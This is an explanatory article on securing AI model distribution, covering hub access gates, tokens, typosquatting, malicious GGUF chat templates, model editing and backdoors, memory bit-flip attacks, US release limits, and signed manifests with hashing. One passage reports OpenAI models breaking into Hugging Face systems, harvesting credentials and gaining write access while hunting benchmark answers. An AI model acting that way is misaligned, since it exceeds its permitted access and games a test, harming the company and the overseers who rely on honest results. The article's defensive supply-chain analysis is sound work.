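# Access Control and Digital Signatures for Distributing and Deploying AI Models

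## How AI models are distributed and where they can be altered

Users receive an AI model as a set of files or use it through an online service that runs from such files. Some publishers put the files on the internet for anyone to download, some give them only to people they approve, and some keep them private and sell access to the running model. In every case, copies of the files pass through several machines before anyone uses the model, and someone can change them on most of those machines. Access control decides who may obtain, replace or use the files. Digital signatures let a recipient check that the files are the ones a particular publisher released. Software engineers have used both for decades but began applying them to AI models much more recently.

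The publisher is the person or organisation that releases a model, and the deployer puts it into service. Deployers usually get models through a hub, a site that stores and distributes models for many publishers. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) scanned the hub Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, when it held 3,273,389 public model repositories. A repository is a folder of files with its version history.

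### What a deployer receives

Nearly all of the data in a distributed model is weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. At two bytes per weight, a common precision for released models, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes and 405 billion take up 810. Repositories can be larger because publishers often include the same weights in more than one format. The repository for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about 2.3 terabytes. Copies for personal computers are smaller, and many use GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face has 226,310 GGUF repositories holding 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each.

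The remaining files are tiny by comparison, but the model does not run properly without them. A configuration file of a few kilobytes records the model's structure, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer, usually several megabytes, cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template is a small program that runs before every reply and assembles the exact text the model reads, including any instructions the user does not see. Düzgün explains that GGUF stores the template in the same file as the weights, while models in the Safetensors and PyTorch formats store it separately.

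Some models also come with Python code, so loading them can run a stranger's program. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. If a user had allowed code from the repository to run, loading the model would have started a program that steals credentials before any weights loaded.

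Templates and configuration files are small, and people tend to treat them as settings that anyone may adjust. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that people often add or edit these files after the publisher has signed the weights, so the signature does not protect the edited files.

### The path from training to the server's memory

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues) adapts a chart of attack points on open-source software to open models. The chart runs from unauthorised changes to the source code, through compromised dependencies, compromised training, the upload of a modified model and the takeover of a hub, to a consumer's use of a compromised model. For a deployer, this last stage needs to be divided further, because the files may still pass through a converter, a storage system and a graphics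 processor's memory.

During training, a company's own staff have the most direct power over a model. In the best-known case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that the intern used malicious code against one of his own team's training tasks. ByteDance dismissed him in August, said that the project and its business had not suffered, and called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to the South China Morning Post. People Matters, a human-resources publication, relays further allegations, including that he altered colleagues' weights and then sat in on the meetings called to find the fault.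 Almost everything known about the case comes from the company or from rumour, but the confirmed part shows that an intern's ordinary access was enough to disrupt training.

Compromised tools can also alter a model, even when the staff using them are honest. Security researchers showed on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a processor, can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers.

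Next the publisher uploads the files. Anyone who controls the publisher's account, for instance through a leaked access token, can replace them. An attacker without access to the account can instead upload an altered copy under a similar name. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name. The two did not bypass that restriction, but it does not protect users who mistype or misread the name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done. The demonstration came from a company with a product to sell, and an article in the AI Incident Database quotes Huynh calling it "mostly an educational example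 with little impact".

At the hub, employees and intruders could swap files for every user at once, or for one chosen user. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, collected credentials there, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that the intruders were OpenAI models looking for the answers to a benchmark test. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. But according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they did obtain write permissions and a stored secret containing 136 keys. They were not trying to change models, but someone who was would start by looking for this kind of access.

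Many users download a model that a third party has converted to another format, instead of the publisher's own files. The conversion often includes quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whoever converts the files rewrites them and can insert anything. Attackers can also target automated converters. *Malice in Chains* (Janus, Bonner and Wickens, 2024) covers ways to hijack the Hugging Face service that converts models to Safetensors, a format meant to be safer to load.

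Düzgün's scan found only five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million that targeted people who use GGUF files, though it could detect only what its author knew how to look for. The five had 2,428 downloads between them. An account named Mir2k had uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote-control program appended after the last block of weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the byte ranges listed in the file's header, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the chat templates to add an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The attack did not depend on changing any weights.

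The deployer then puts its chosen version into its own storage, from which each new server loads a copy. At this step, an administrator or anyone who has stolen an administrator's credentials could tamper with the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list an "insider or operator" with privileged access to model versions and deployment settings as a separate type of attacker. The evidence for this step is thinner than for the others. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) argues by analogy that attacks already seen on software dependencies carry over directly to models. It also notes that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual, so a swapped file could well go unnoticed.

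Even a model file that passes every check can be altered in memory after it is loaded. The Rowhammer attack reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits stored there. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, made it work on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. They flipped only eight bits, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. One flip can do this much damage because the 16-bit format FP16 stores a number as a sign, a five-bit exponent and a ten-bit fraction, and the top bit of the exponent is worth 16. Turning that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and overwhelms the weights around it.

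That attack required a program running on the same graphics processor as the victim's, with the memory's error correction switched off. NVIDIA advised switching it on. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, and a takeover of a system with an A6000 even though error correction was enabled. Both papers tested GDDR6 memory, whereas NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server processors use a different kind, so the results don't necessarily apply to large data centres.

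### Why reading the weights does not reveal a change

Tampering is hard to detect by inspecting a model's weights. A weights file contains billions of small decimal numbers. No single number stands for a fact or a rule, and there is no source code to compare them with. PoisonGPT, for example, was created with Rank-One Model Editing, which adds to one of the model's matrices a second matrix built from a single column and a single row of numbers. The sum is another matrix of ordinary-looking numbers. In a 2023 post on its security blog, Google compared inspecting weights to reverse-engineering a finished program in search of malware, and judged inspection insufficient to establish whether anyone had injected bad behaviour.

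Testing can reveal an alteration only if the tester's questions cover it. Huynh and Hardouin measured a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is limited evidence that such edits are hard to detect, since a toxicity benchmark wouldn't be expected to cover the moon landing, and a history quiz might have caught the edit at once. But the attacker chooses the false fact, or the phrase that triggers a backdoor, and the tester has to guess it from among practically endless possibilities.

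A deployer also cannot check a model by repeating the training and comparing results. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to arrive at the same weights twice, and retraining would also be expensive. The deployer can instead compare its copy with one it already trusts. Cryptography makes that comparison short enough to be practical and possible without having the trusted copy at hand.

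### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one word or two terabytes of weights. Even a small change to the input produces an unrelated digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same digest, so if the digests match, the deployer can take the files to be identical.

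An intruder who replaces a file can also replace the digest published beside it, so a digest is only as trustworthy as its source. Digital signatures address this problem with a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. In practice, no one can work out the private key from the public key.

To sign model files M, the publisher's software computes their digest H(M) with a hash function H, then combines the digest with the private key to make a signature, s = Sign(private key, H(M)). *Sentry* (2025) describes this procedure for the signing system Sigstore. The deployer, who has received files M′, computes H(M′) and runs Verify(public key, H(M′), s), which succeeds only if M′ is the same as M and the two keys belong together. A valid signature therefore guarantees that someone with the private key signed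 exactly these bytes, but an honest publisher can still unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor.

The deployer still needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named person, organisation or account. A certificate authority signs and issues it after checking the identity. Anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the authority and must already have the authority's own public key, which normally comes with the checking software.

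### Confidentiality, integrity and authenticity

These tools serve different aims, and users can easily mistake the protection one provides for that of another. Confidentiality concerns who can read the model, integrity whether it has changed, and authenticity who released it. Natanzi and Tang define integrity more broadly to include the correctness of the model's behaviour. Signatures verify integrity only in the narrower sense that the files are byte-for-byte identical to those the publisher signed.

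Users can download a gated model's files only after the publisher grants their request. Suppose the publisher approves a hospital, and an intruder at the hub then edits the model's chat template. The gate still blocks unapproved users, but it doesn't detect the edit, so the hospital downloads the altered template with a valid access token. If the publisher had signed all the files and the hospital had checked the signature, the check would have failed.

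A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since the digest was computed, but not who published it. If the makers of PoisonGPT had posted a digest on their page, every download would have matched it. Google argues that signatures make such attacks detectable because a tampered model either fails the check or can be traced to its signer. This is true as long as the deployer compares the name on the certificate with the name it expected, since the owner of the misspelled account "EleuterAI" can validly sign as "EleuterAI".

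A signature also doesn't keep a model private. If a hospital employee copies the model files and their signature to a competitor, the competitor can verify them just as the hospital did.

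## Controlling who may download, publish or use a model

A hub has to control which accounts may download a model's files and which may change them. On Hugging Face, anyone can download the files of an ordinary public model, but only accounts with write permission can change them.

### A gated download, step by step

Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes an access gate that the company also offers for models. The publisher turns on the gate in the repository's settings and chooses how to approve users. Under automatic approval, the default, users get access as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. Under manual approval, each request stays pending until the publisher accepts or rejects it. The publisher can also add fields to the request form, such as the user's company, country and intended use, or a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only.

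Automatic approval turns away almost nobody. It mainly gives the publisher a list of names, email addresses and request dates. Manual approval can do more, but only if someone checks the answers, since a user can type any company name into a text field.

The user must log in and request access in a browser. After approval, the browser can download the files directly, but a script or a server must send an access token with its request for a file. The token is a secret string that lets a program act with the user's permissions. The hub's server finds the account the token belongs to, then checks that the publisher has approved that account and that the token's permissions cover this repository. If so, it sends the file. The downloaded copy is an ordinary file that opens on any machine without a token.

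Some deployers go through this check every time a server starts. Hugging Face now offers software packages without the weights in the Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models prepared for Dell's machines. These packages download the weights at start-up, so the operator of a gated model has to supply a token each time.

A publisher can reject a user it has already approved, at any time and without notice, even if the approval was automatic. The user then sees a rejection message and cannot ask again. The publisher can instead cancel the approval, which returns the user to the pending list. Both actions block further downloads, but the user keeps any copy already downloaded.

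Hugging Face grants access to gated models to individual users, never to a whole organisation. Suppose a hospital wants to run a gated model. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends that one employee request access and create a token that can read only that model, for the hospital's software to use. This limits the damage if the token leaks. But the publisher's access list shows only that employee, however many people use the model, and if the publisher rejects the employee, any server the hospital sets up afterwards cannot download the files.

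Members of the organisation that publishes a gated repository usually don't have to request access. Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos*, a 2026 change to the hub's documentation, describes a setting that requires them to do so. Administrators and the person who created the repository still have direct access.

### Who may publish under a name

A repository's full name consists of the owner's account name and the model's name, as in EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b. If the owner is an organisation, its administrators control access to repositories by giving each member a role, according to Hugging Face's *Organizations*. Members with the read role can download private models, those with the write role can also upload, and administrators can also manage the organisation.

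A token never gives a program more rights than its owner has. In set notation, what the program may do is the intersection of two sets:

permitted actions = (actions the token covers) ∩ (actions its owner may take)

A Hugging Face read token gives access to everything its owner can read, including private repositories. A write token also allows changes to everything its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner lists, which may be a single model. If an engineer with the write role in four organisations creates a write token just to upload one model, a thief who obtains it could overwrite models in all four. Hugging Face therefore recommends using a separate token for each application and only fine-grained tokens in production.

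Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes a policy that lets an organisation refuse all read and write tokens and accept only fine-grained ones, and a stricter policy that also requires an administrator to approve each token. By default, an organisation accepts every token. Administrators can look for tokens that have overly broad permissions or have not been replaced in a long time. They can deny a token and approve it again later, or permanently revoke its access to the organisation, though a revoked token still works elsewhere. These controls require a paid plan, and only the Enterprise plan lets administrators revoke tokens, so a volunteer group that publishes a popular model from a free account has to rely on its members being careful.

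Publishers can also avoid storing a token. Many upload from a build system, which tests and packages software automatically, and used to keep a long-lived token there. Since June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) has let them publish without storing one. At the start of each run, the build system proves its identity to the hub and receives a token that covers one repository and soon expires, so a thief who finds it in an old log can't use it. Enterprise customers can also create service accounts, which belong to the organisation instead of a person, so uploads don't stop when an employee leaves.

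### Leaked tokens and excessive write permission

In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed tokens. SecurityWeek reported that Lasso found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes the 655 as organisations, but Lasso's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, refers to users, so the number of tokens that could have altered an organisation's models was much closer to 77.

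The exposed tokens gave access to some of the most widely used open models of the time. According to TechTarget, these included Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom. The hub would have accepted altered weights from anyone who held one of these tokens, but deployers could detect the change if the original weights were signed with a key stored elsewhere.

Lasso's count is three years old, so it is a poor guide to how many tokens are exposed today. Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it, without needing any rights over the owner's account. The finder submits the token to a public address, and the hub disables it everywhere and emails the owner. The address returns the same reply whether or not the token exists, so attackers can't use it to test guesses. This process helps only if an honest person finds the token first. Hugging Face itself also lost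 secrets in July 2026, when intruders entered its systems and gained write permissions.

Publishers can also give write permission to an insecure program. The hub's Safetensors conversion bot submits converted models to their owners as proposed changes. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers built a malicious PyTorch model that let them impersonate the bot. They could then have sent changes to any repository whose owner trusted the bot, and replaced the models there. It was reasonable for each owner to trust the bot, but their shared reliance on it made it a single point of failure.

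### Imitation names and abandoned names

Criminals have since copied the PoisonGPT trick of uploading under an imitation name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks someone uploaded a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included instructions to run a script. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on Windows the script downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data.

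The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May. By then it was among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer believes someone almost certainly inflated both figures, so the number of real victims is unknown. The inflated counts were probably part of the trick, because people who cannot judge a publisher by its name often judge it by its popularity. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository.

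An attacker can sometimes take over a model's exact name. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the example of an invented company, DentalAI, whose model other people's software downloads by name. If DentalAI deletes its account, that software gets an error until an attacker registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model under the old name. The software then downloads the attacker's model.

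The problem is harder to notice when a company moves its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users see no error and have no reason to update their code. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same code fetches the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI listed models from Hugging Face that it had verified as deployable, including some whose author accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the missing account names, recreated the model and hid code in it that connected back to their machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the container, the isolated compartment in which it ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found reusable names written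 into thousands of open-source projects.

The experiment didn't get beyond the container on Google's platform, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared, and it now blocks those models from being deployed. This protects Google's customers, but anyone else who downloads a model by name alone is still exposed, because someone other than the original author may now hold that name.

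### Why a gate loses its force once someone has a copy

Limits on who may download a model can fail soon after release, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta announced four models with 7 to 65 billion weights and offered them under a non-commercial licence to researchers, whose applications it reviewed case by case. About a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users supply to one another with no central server. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not take the files back from people who already had them.

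A single leak is enough to end control over who uses a model, because a copy works as well as the original. The chance of a leak grows with the number of approved users. If each of n users independently passes the files on with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a thousand users with a probability of one in a thousand each, the chance is 63%. This figure is only an illustration, since real users aren't independent or equally trustworthy, but it shows why careful vetting cannot contain a popular model for long.

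Blocking the person who leaked a model's files from further downloads doesn't remove the copies other people already have. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A licence can still be enforced against people who can be identified and sued, which includes most companies but few criminals. To keep technical control of the files after delivery, a publisher has to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved hardware.

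### Serving a model without releasing it

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check every request, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the controls around a model released this way in June 2026. Separate programs screen the output for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content as the model writes it. In risky cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Someone who had the weights could run the model without these programs. OpenAI also reviews accounts across many conversations, and it gives some customers more freedom for legitimate security work.

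Such controls are only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its customers. A login shows that someone has a password, and a payment card provides little evidence of the user's nationality. Few companies needed to know users' nationality until 2026. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing it.

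Limiting a model to a few approved users does not always keep others out. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a limited number of companies access to Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access that same day and were still using the model regularly about two weeks later. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

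Bloomberg based its report on one anonymous source and documents it had seen. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. If the account is right, the weak point was a legitimate login at a vendor, and each additional partner or contractor adds more such logins. The damage was also easier to contain than with LLaMA, because the intruders were using the model on servers they didn't control, and Anthropic could shut them out once it knew which accounts to close.

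### US government limits on release in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves who could use a new model. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

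The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The public may wait longer, since that release is limited to the partners. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

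Ten days later, the government used a different power. On the evening of 12 June, it sent Anthropic an export control directive covering the company's two newest models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

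Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor weaknesses without a bypass. The directive gave no details, and this is the company's own description of a complaint against it. Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the government had not followed a transparent process set out in law.

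The legal basis is also uncertain. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory fits hosted models poorly, because their outputs don't exist until somebody asks for them and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access does not count as release. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

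The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. When Fortune (2026) reported this on 27 June, Anthropic was negotiating over Fable 5, and it was still unclear what the company had done to satisfy officials. The controls ended on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

In the meantime, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving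 access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

Critics on both sides of American politics say the outcome is licensing in practice. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made it risky for any other company to refuse a request. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by 26 June. The order's text contradicts this view, but OpenAI's delay of a launch, which no published rule required, is evidence for it.

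The framework was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, concedes there that an administration may sometimes have good reason to act against a dangerous model, but he objects that this one acts in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

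### The case for gates and the case for open release

Gates are most useful to publishers who need to know their users. A Stanford laboratory that hosts several medical models asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training, according to its forum post *Gated Models*. Most of its applicants are identifiable, employed researchers, who have something to lose by breaking the terms. A publisher can also use its list of approved users to warn them about a fault, which it cannot do when downloads are anonymous.

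The main argument for keeping a powerful model behind a service is that the company can still correct mistakes. OpenAI used its limited preview to look for weaknesses in its safeguards and for legitimate work they blocked by accident, and it could correct both before the wider launch. The public evidence that such delays prevent harm is weak, because it consists mainly of the companies' own descriptions. But the argument doesn't depend on proof of past harm, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model a month after launch can still restrict the model, whereas a company that has published the weights can only warn people.

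Supporters of open release point to the legitimate users whom gated access shuts out. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an academic at the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reconsider a rejected application for an image model, which the academic wants to use for non-commercial research on robots. The Stanford laboratory complains that the hub's website gives it no way to tell rejected applicants what they did wrong, so someone who made a mistake on the form gets no explanation and cannot try again. Decisions can also be inconsistent. The forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* concerns a user whom Meta had approved on its own site but not on Hugging Face. These are individual complaints, and nobody has published the share of honest applicants that publishers reject.

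The June shutdown strengthened the case for open release. Customers of Fable 5 lost the model in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would have kept working, whatever happened between the publisher and the government.

Much of the industry opposed the limits on open-weight models that the administration was considering in July 2026, and Nvidia organised an open letter against them. Masnick (2026), in *frontier models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. The signatures are better evidence of the companies' commercial interests than of whether open-weight models are safe, because Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

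Both sides accept that publication is irreversible, but they disagree about how much danger a given model adds beyond that of models already in circulation. Open release of a model that adds little danger barely reduces safety and spares honest users a wait. Gated downloads are a poor compromise for a model that adds a lot, because they inconvenience researchers who follow the rules and fail the first time somebody shares the files.

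## Listing and hashing the files of a model

A deployer can check whether its copy of a model is genuine by using a manifest, a list of the model's files with the digest of each. The publisher signs the manifest, and the deployer hashes its own files and compares the digests with those listed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format built on this idea. An OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit.

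### Why publishers sign one list

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but a signature on one file proves nothing about the other files. Suppose version 1 of a model has a faulty chat template, which the publisher corrects in version 2. An intruder at the hub could serve the weights of version 2 with the template of version 1, and every signature would be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that users can also mix signed files themselves and end up with incompatible parts. An intruder could also delete a file, because no signature records that it should be there. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, calls the problem "integrity drift" and adds that users would have to fetch and check many signatures instead of one.

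At the other extreme, the publisher could treat the whole folder as one long file and sign a single digest. That rules out mixing, but the publisher has to hash hundreds of gigabytes again after changing a one-kilobyte configuration file. A deployer also can't check one file without having all the others, which is awkward when a hub offers the same weights in several formats and the deployer downloads only one.

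Because a hash function can process a file piece by piece, Red Hat overstates the memory needed when it also objects that checking a single signature means loading the entire model. When the developers of Sigstore's model-signing library signed models of up to 2.3 terabytes, memory use peaked at 685 megabytes.

A manifest records a model's files as one set with a separate digest for each, so software can hash several files at once and check only those the deployer uses. The Coalition for Secure AI considers a single hash good enough for small models. A deployer that checks only part of a model should decide beforehand which files it needs, because if its software skips missing files, an intruder can remove one without causing the check to fail.

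### Making a manifest

The software first selects the files to include. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) leaves out files belonging to git, the version-control tool, by default. The signature file must also be left out, because it doesn't exist until signing is finished.

Whoever hashes a model must also decide how to handle symbolic links, which point to files stored elsewhere, possibly outside the model's folder, where other programs may change them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users explicitly allow such links when they check the company's models.

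The software then hashes each file, using SHA-256 or another hash function such as BLAKE2. It can cut a large file into n pieces, called shards, and hash them at the same time. It then joins the results end to end, written ||, and hashes them once more:

file digest = H(H(C₁) || H(C₂) || … || H(Cₙ))

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the shards, each one gigabyte in the developers' tests. The result differs from the file's plain SHA-256 digest and depends on the shard size, so the deployer has to use the publisher's settings. The software can detect these settings from the signature, according to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library.

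Next the software puts the list into a fixed order and format. Two computers may list the same folder in different orders, and two programs may write the same list with different spacing. Either difference would change the list's digest even if the model files were identical. Sigstore's library keeps the order consistent by sorting the files alphabetically by full path.

Finally, the software can compute a root digest from the finished list, a short value that identifies the whole model. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by a developer with the username ralphbean, describes signed claims that use the root digest to identify the model they describe. securesign's *Model Transparency*, which documents another version of the library, includes a command that computes only the model's digest, excluding the same files as it would for signing. Two people who exclude different files can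 therefore get different root digests from identical models.

### An example with three files

For example, a model might have a chat template, a configuration file and one 16-gigabyte file of weights. The publisher hashes each file, lists the names and digests in alphabetical order, and hashes that list to get the root. Somebody then changes the number of layers in the configuration file from 32 to 31. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

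| Item | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| config.json | e04b | **59d2** |
| model.safetensors | 31f8 | 31f8 |
| Root digest of the list | c6e5 | **08ba** |

The configuration file's digest changes, which changes the list and therefore the root. The other two digests stay the same. A deployer who compares only the roots learns that something is wrong, but comparing the lists also shows which file changed. An intruder could write the new digest into the manifest, but the publisher's signature over the manifest would then fail verification.

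If the publisher made the change itself, it needs to hash only the small configuration file and the list, then sign again. It can reuse the digest of the weights as long as it is sure that nobody has changed them. A deployer that has just downloaded the model can't be sure of this and must hash all 16 gigabytes.

The list should include the file names as well as the digests. If the publisher hashed only the three digests in order, someone could rename config.json to config.old without changing the root, and the software that loads the model would no longer find its configuration.

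Red Hat demonstrates the check on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model. It signs the model, verifies it successfully, then deletes config.json and runs the check again. This time the check fails because the manifest lists a file that is no longer in the folder.

### Sequential, Merkle and lattice hashing

A file of weights can be so large that the way the software hashes it matters. SHA-256 normally works sequentially. It divides the input into 64-byte blocks and combines each block with the result of the previous step:

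sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, block k)

The last result is the digest. Each step has to wait for the previous one to finish, so extra processor cores don't help hash a single file faster. If a block near the beginning changes, the software has to repeat almost all of the work.

A Merkle tree removes this dependence. The software hashes every block separately, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

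parent = H(left || right)

The software hashes the digests in pairs, level by level, until one digest, the root, remains. With four blocks whose digests are h₁ to h₄, the root is H(H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄)). If the third block changes, the software recomputes h₃, the parent of h₃ and h₄, and the root, and reuses the other digests. For n blocks, it has to hash the changed block and about log₂ n pairs of digests. A 16-gigabyte file in blocks of 8,192 bytes has about two million blocks, so a change to one block requires hashing that block and about 21 pairs of digests. The software has to store the tree to reuse its digests, which takes about 125 megabytes with 32-byte digests.

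Lattice hashing combines the block digests by addition. It treats each digest as a row of small numbers and adds the rows column by column, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number q:

LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

For example, a single column with q = 65,536 might have three blocks whose digests are 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000. Their sum is 80,000, which equals 14,464 modulo 65,536. If the second digest changes to 5,000, the software subtracts 30,000 from 14,464 and adds 5,000 to get −10,536, which equals 55,000 modulo 65,536. Adding 40,000, 5,000 and 10,000 directly gives the same result. Updating a block therefore takes one subtraction and one addition per column, however many blocks there are, and the software doesn't need to keep a tree.

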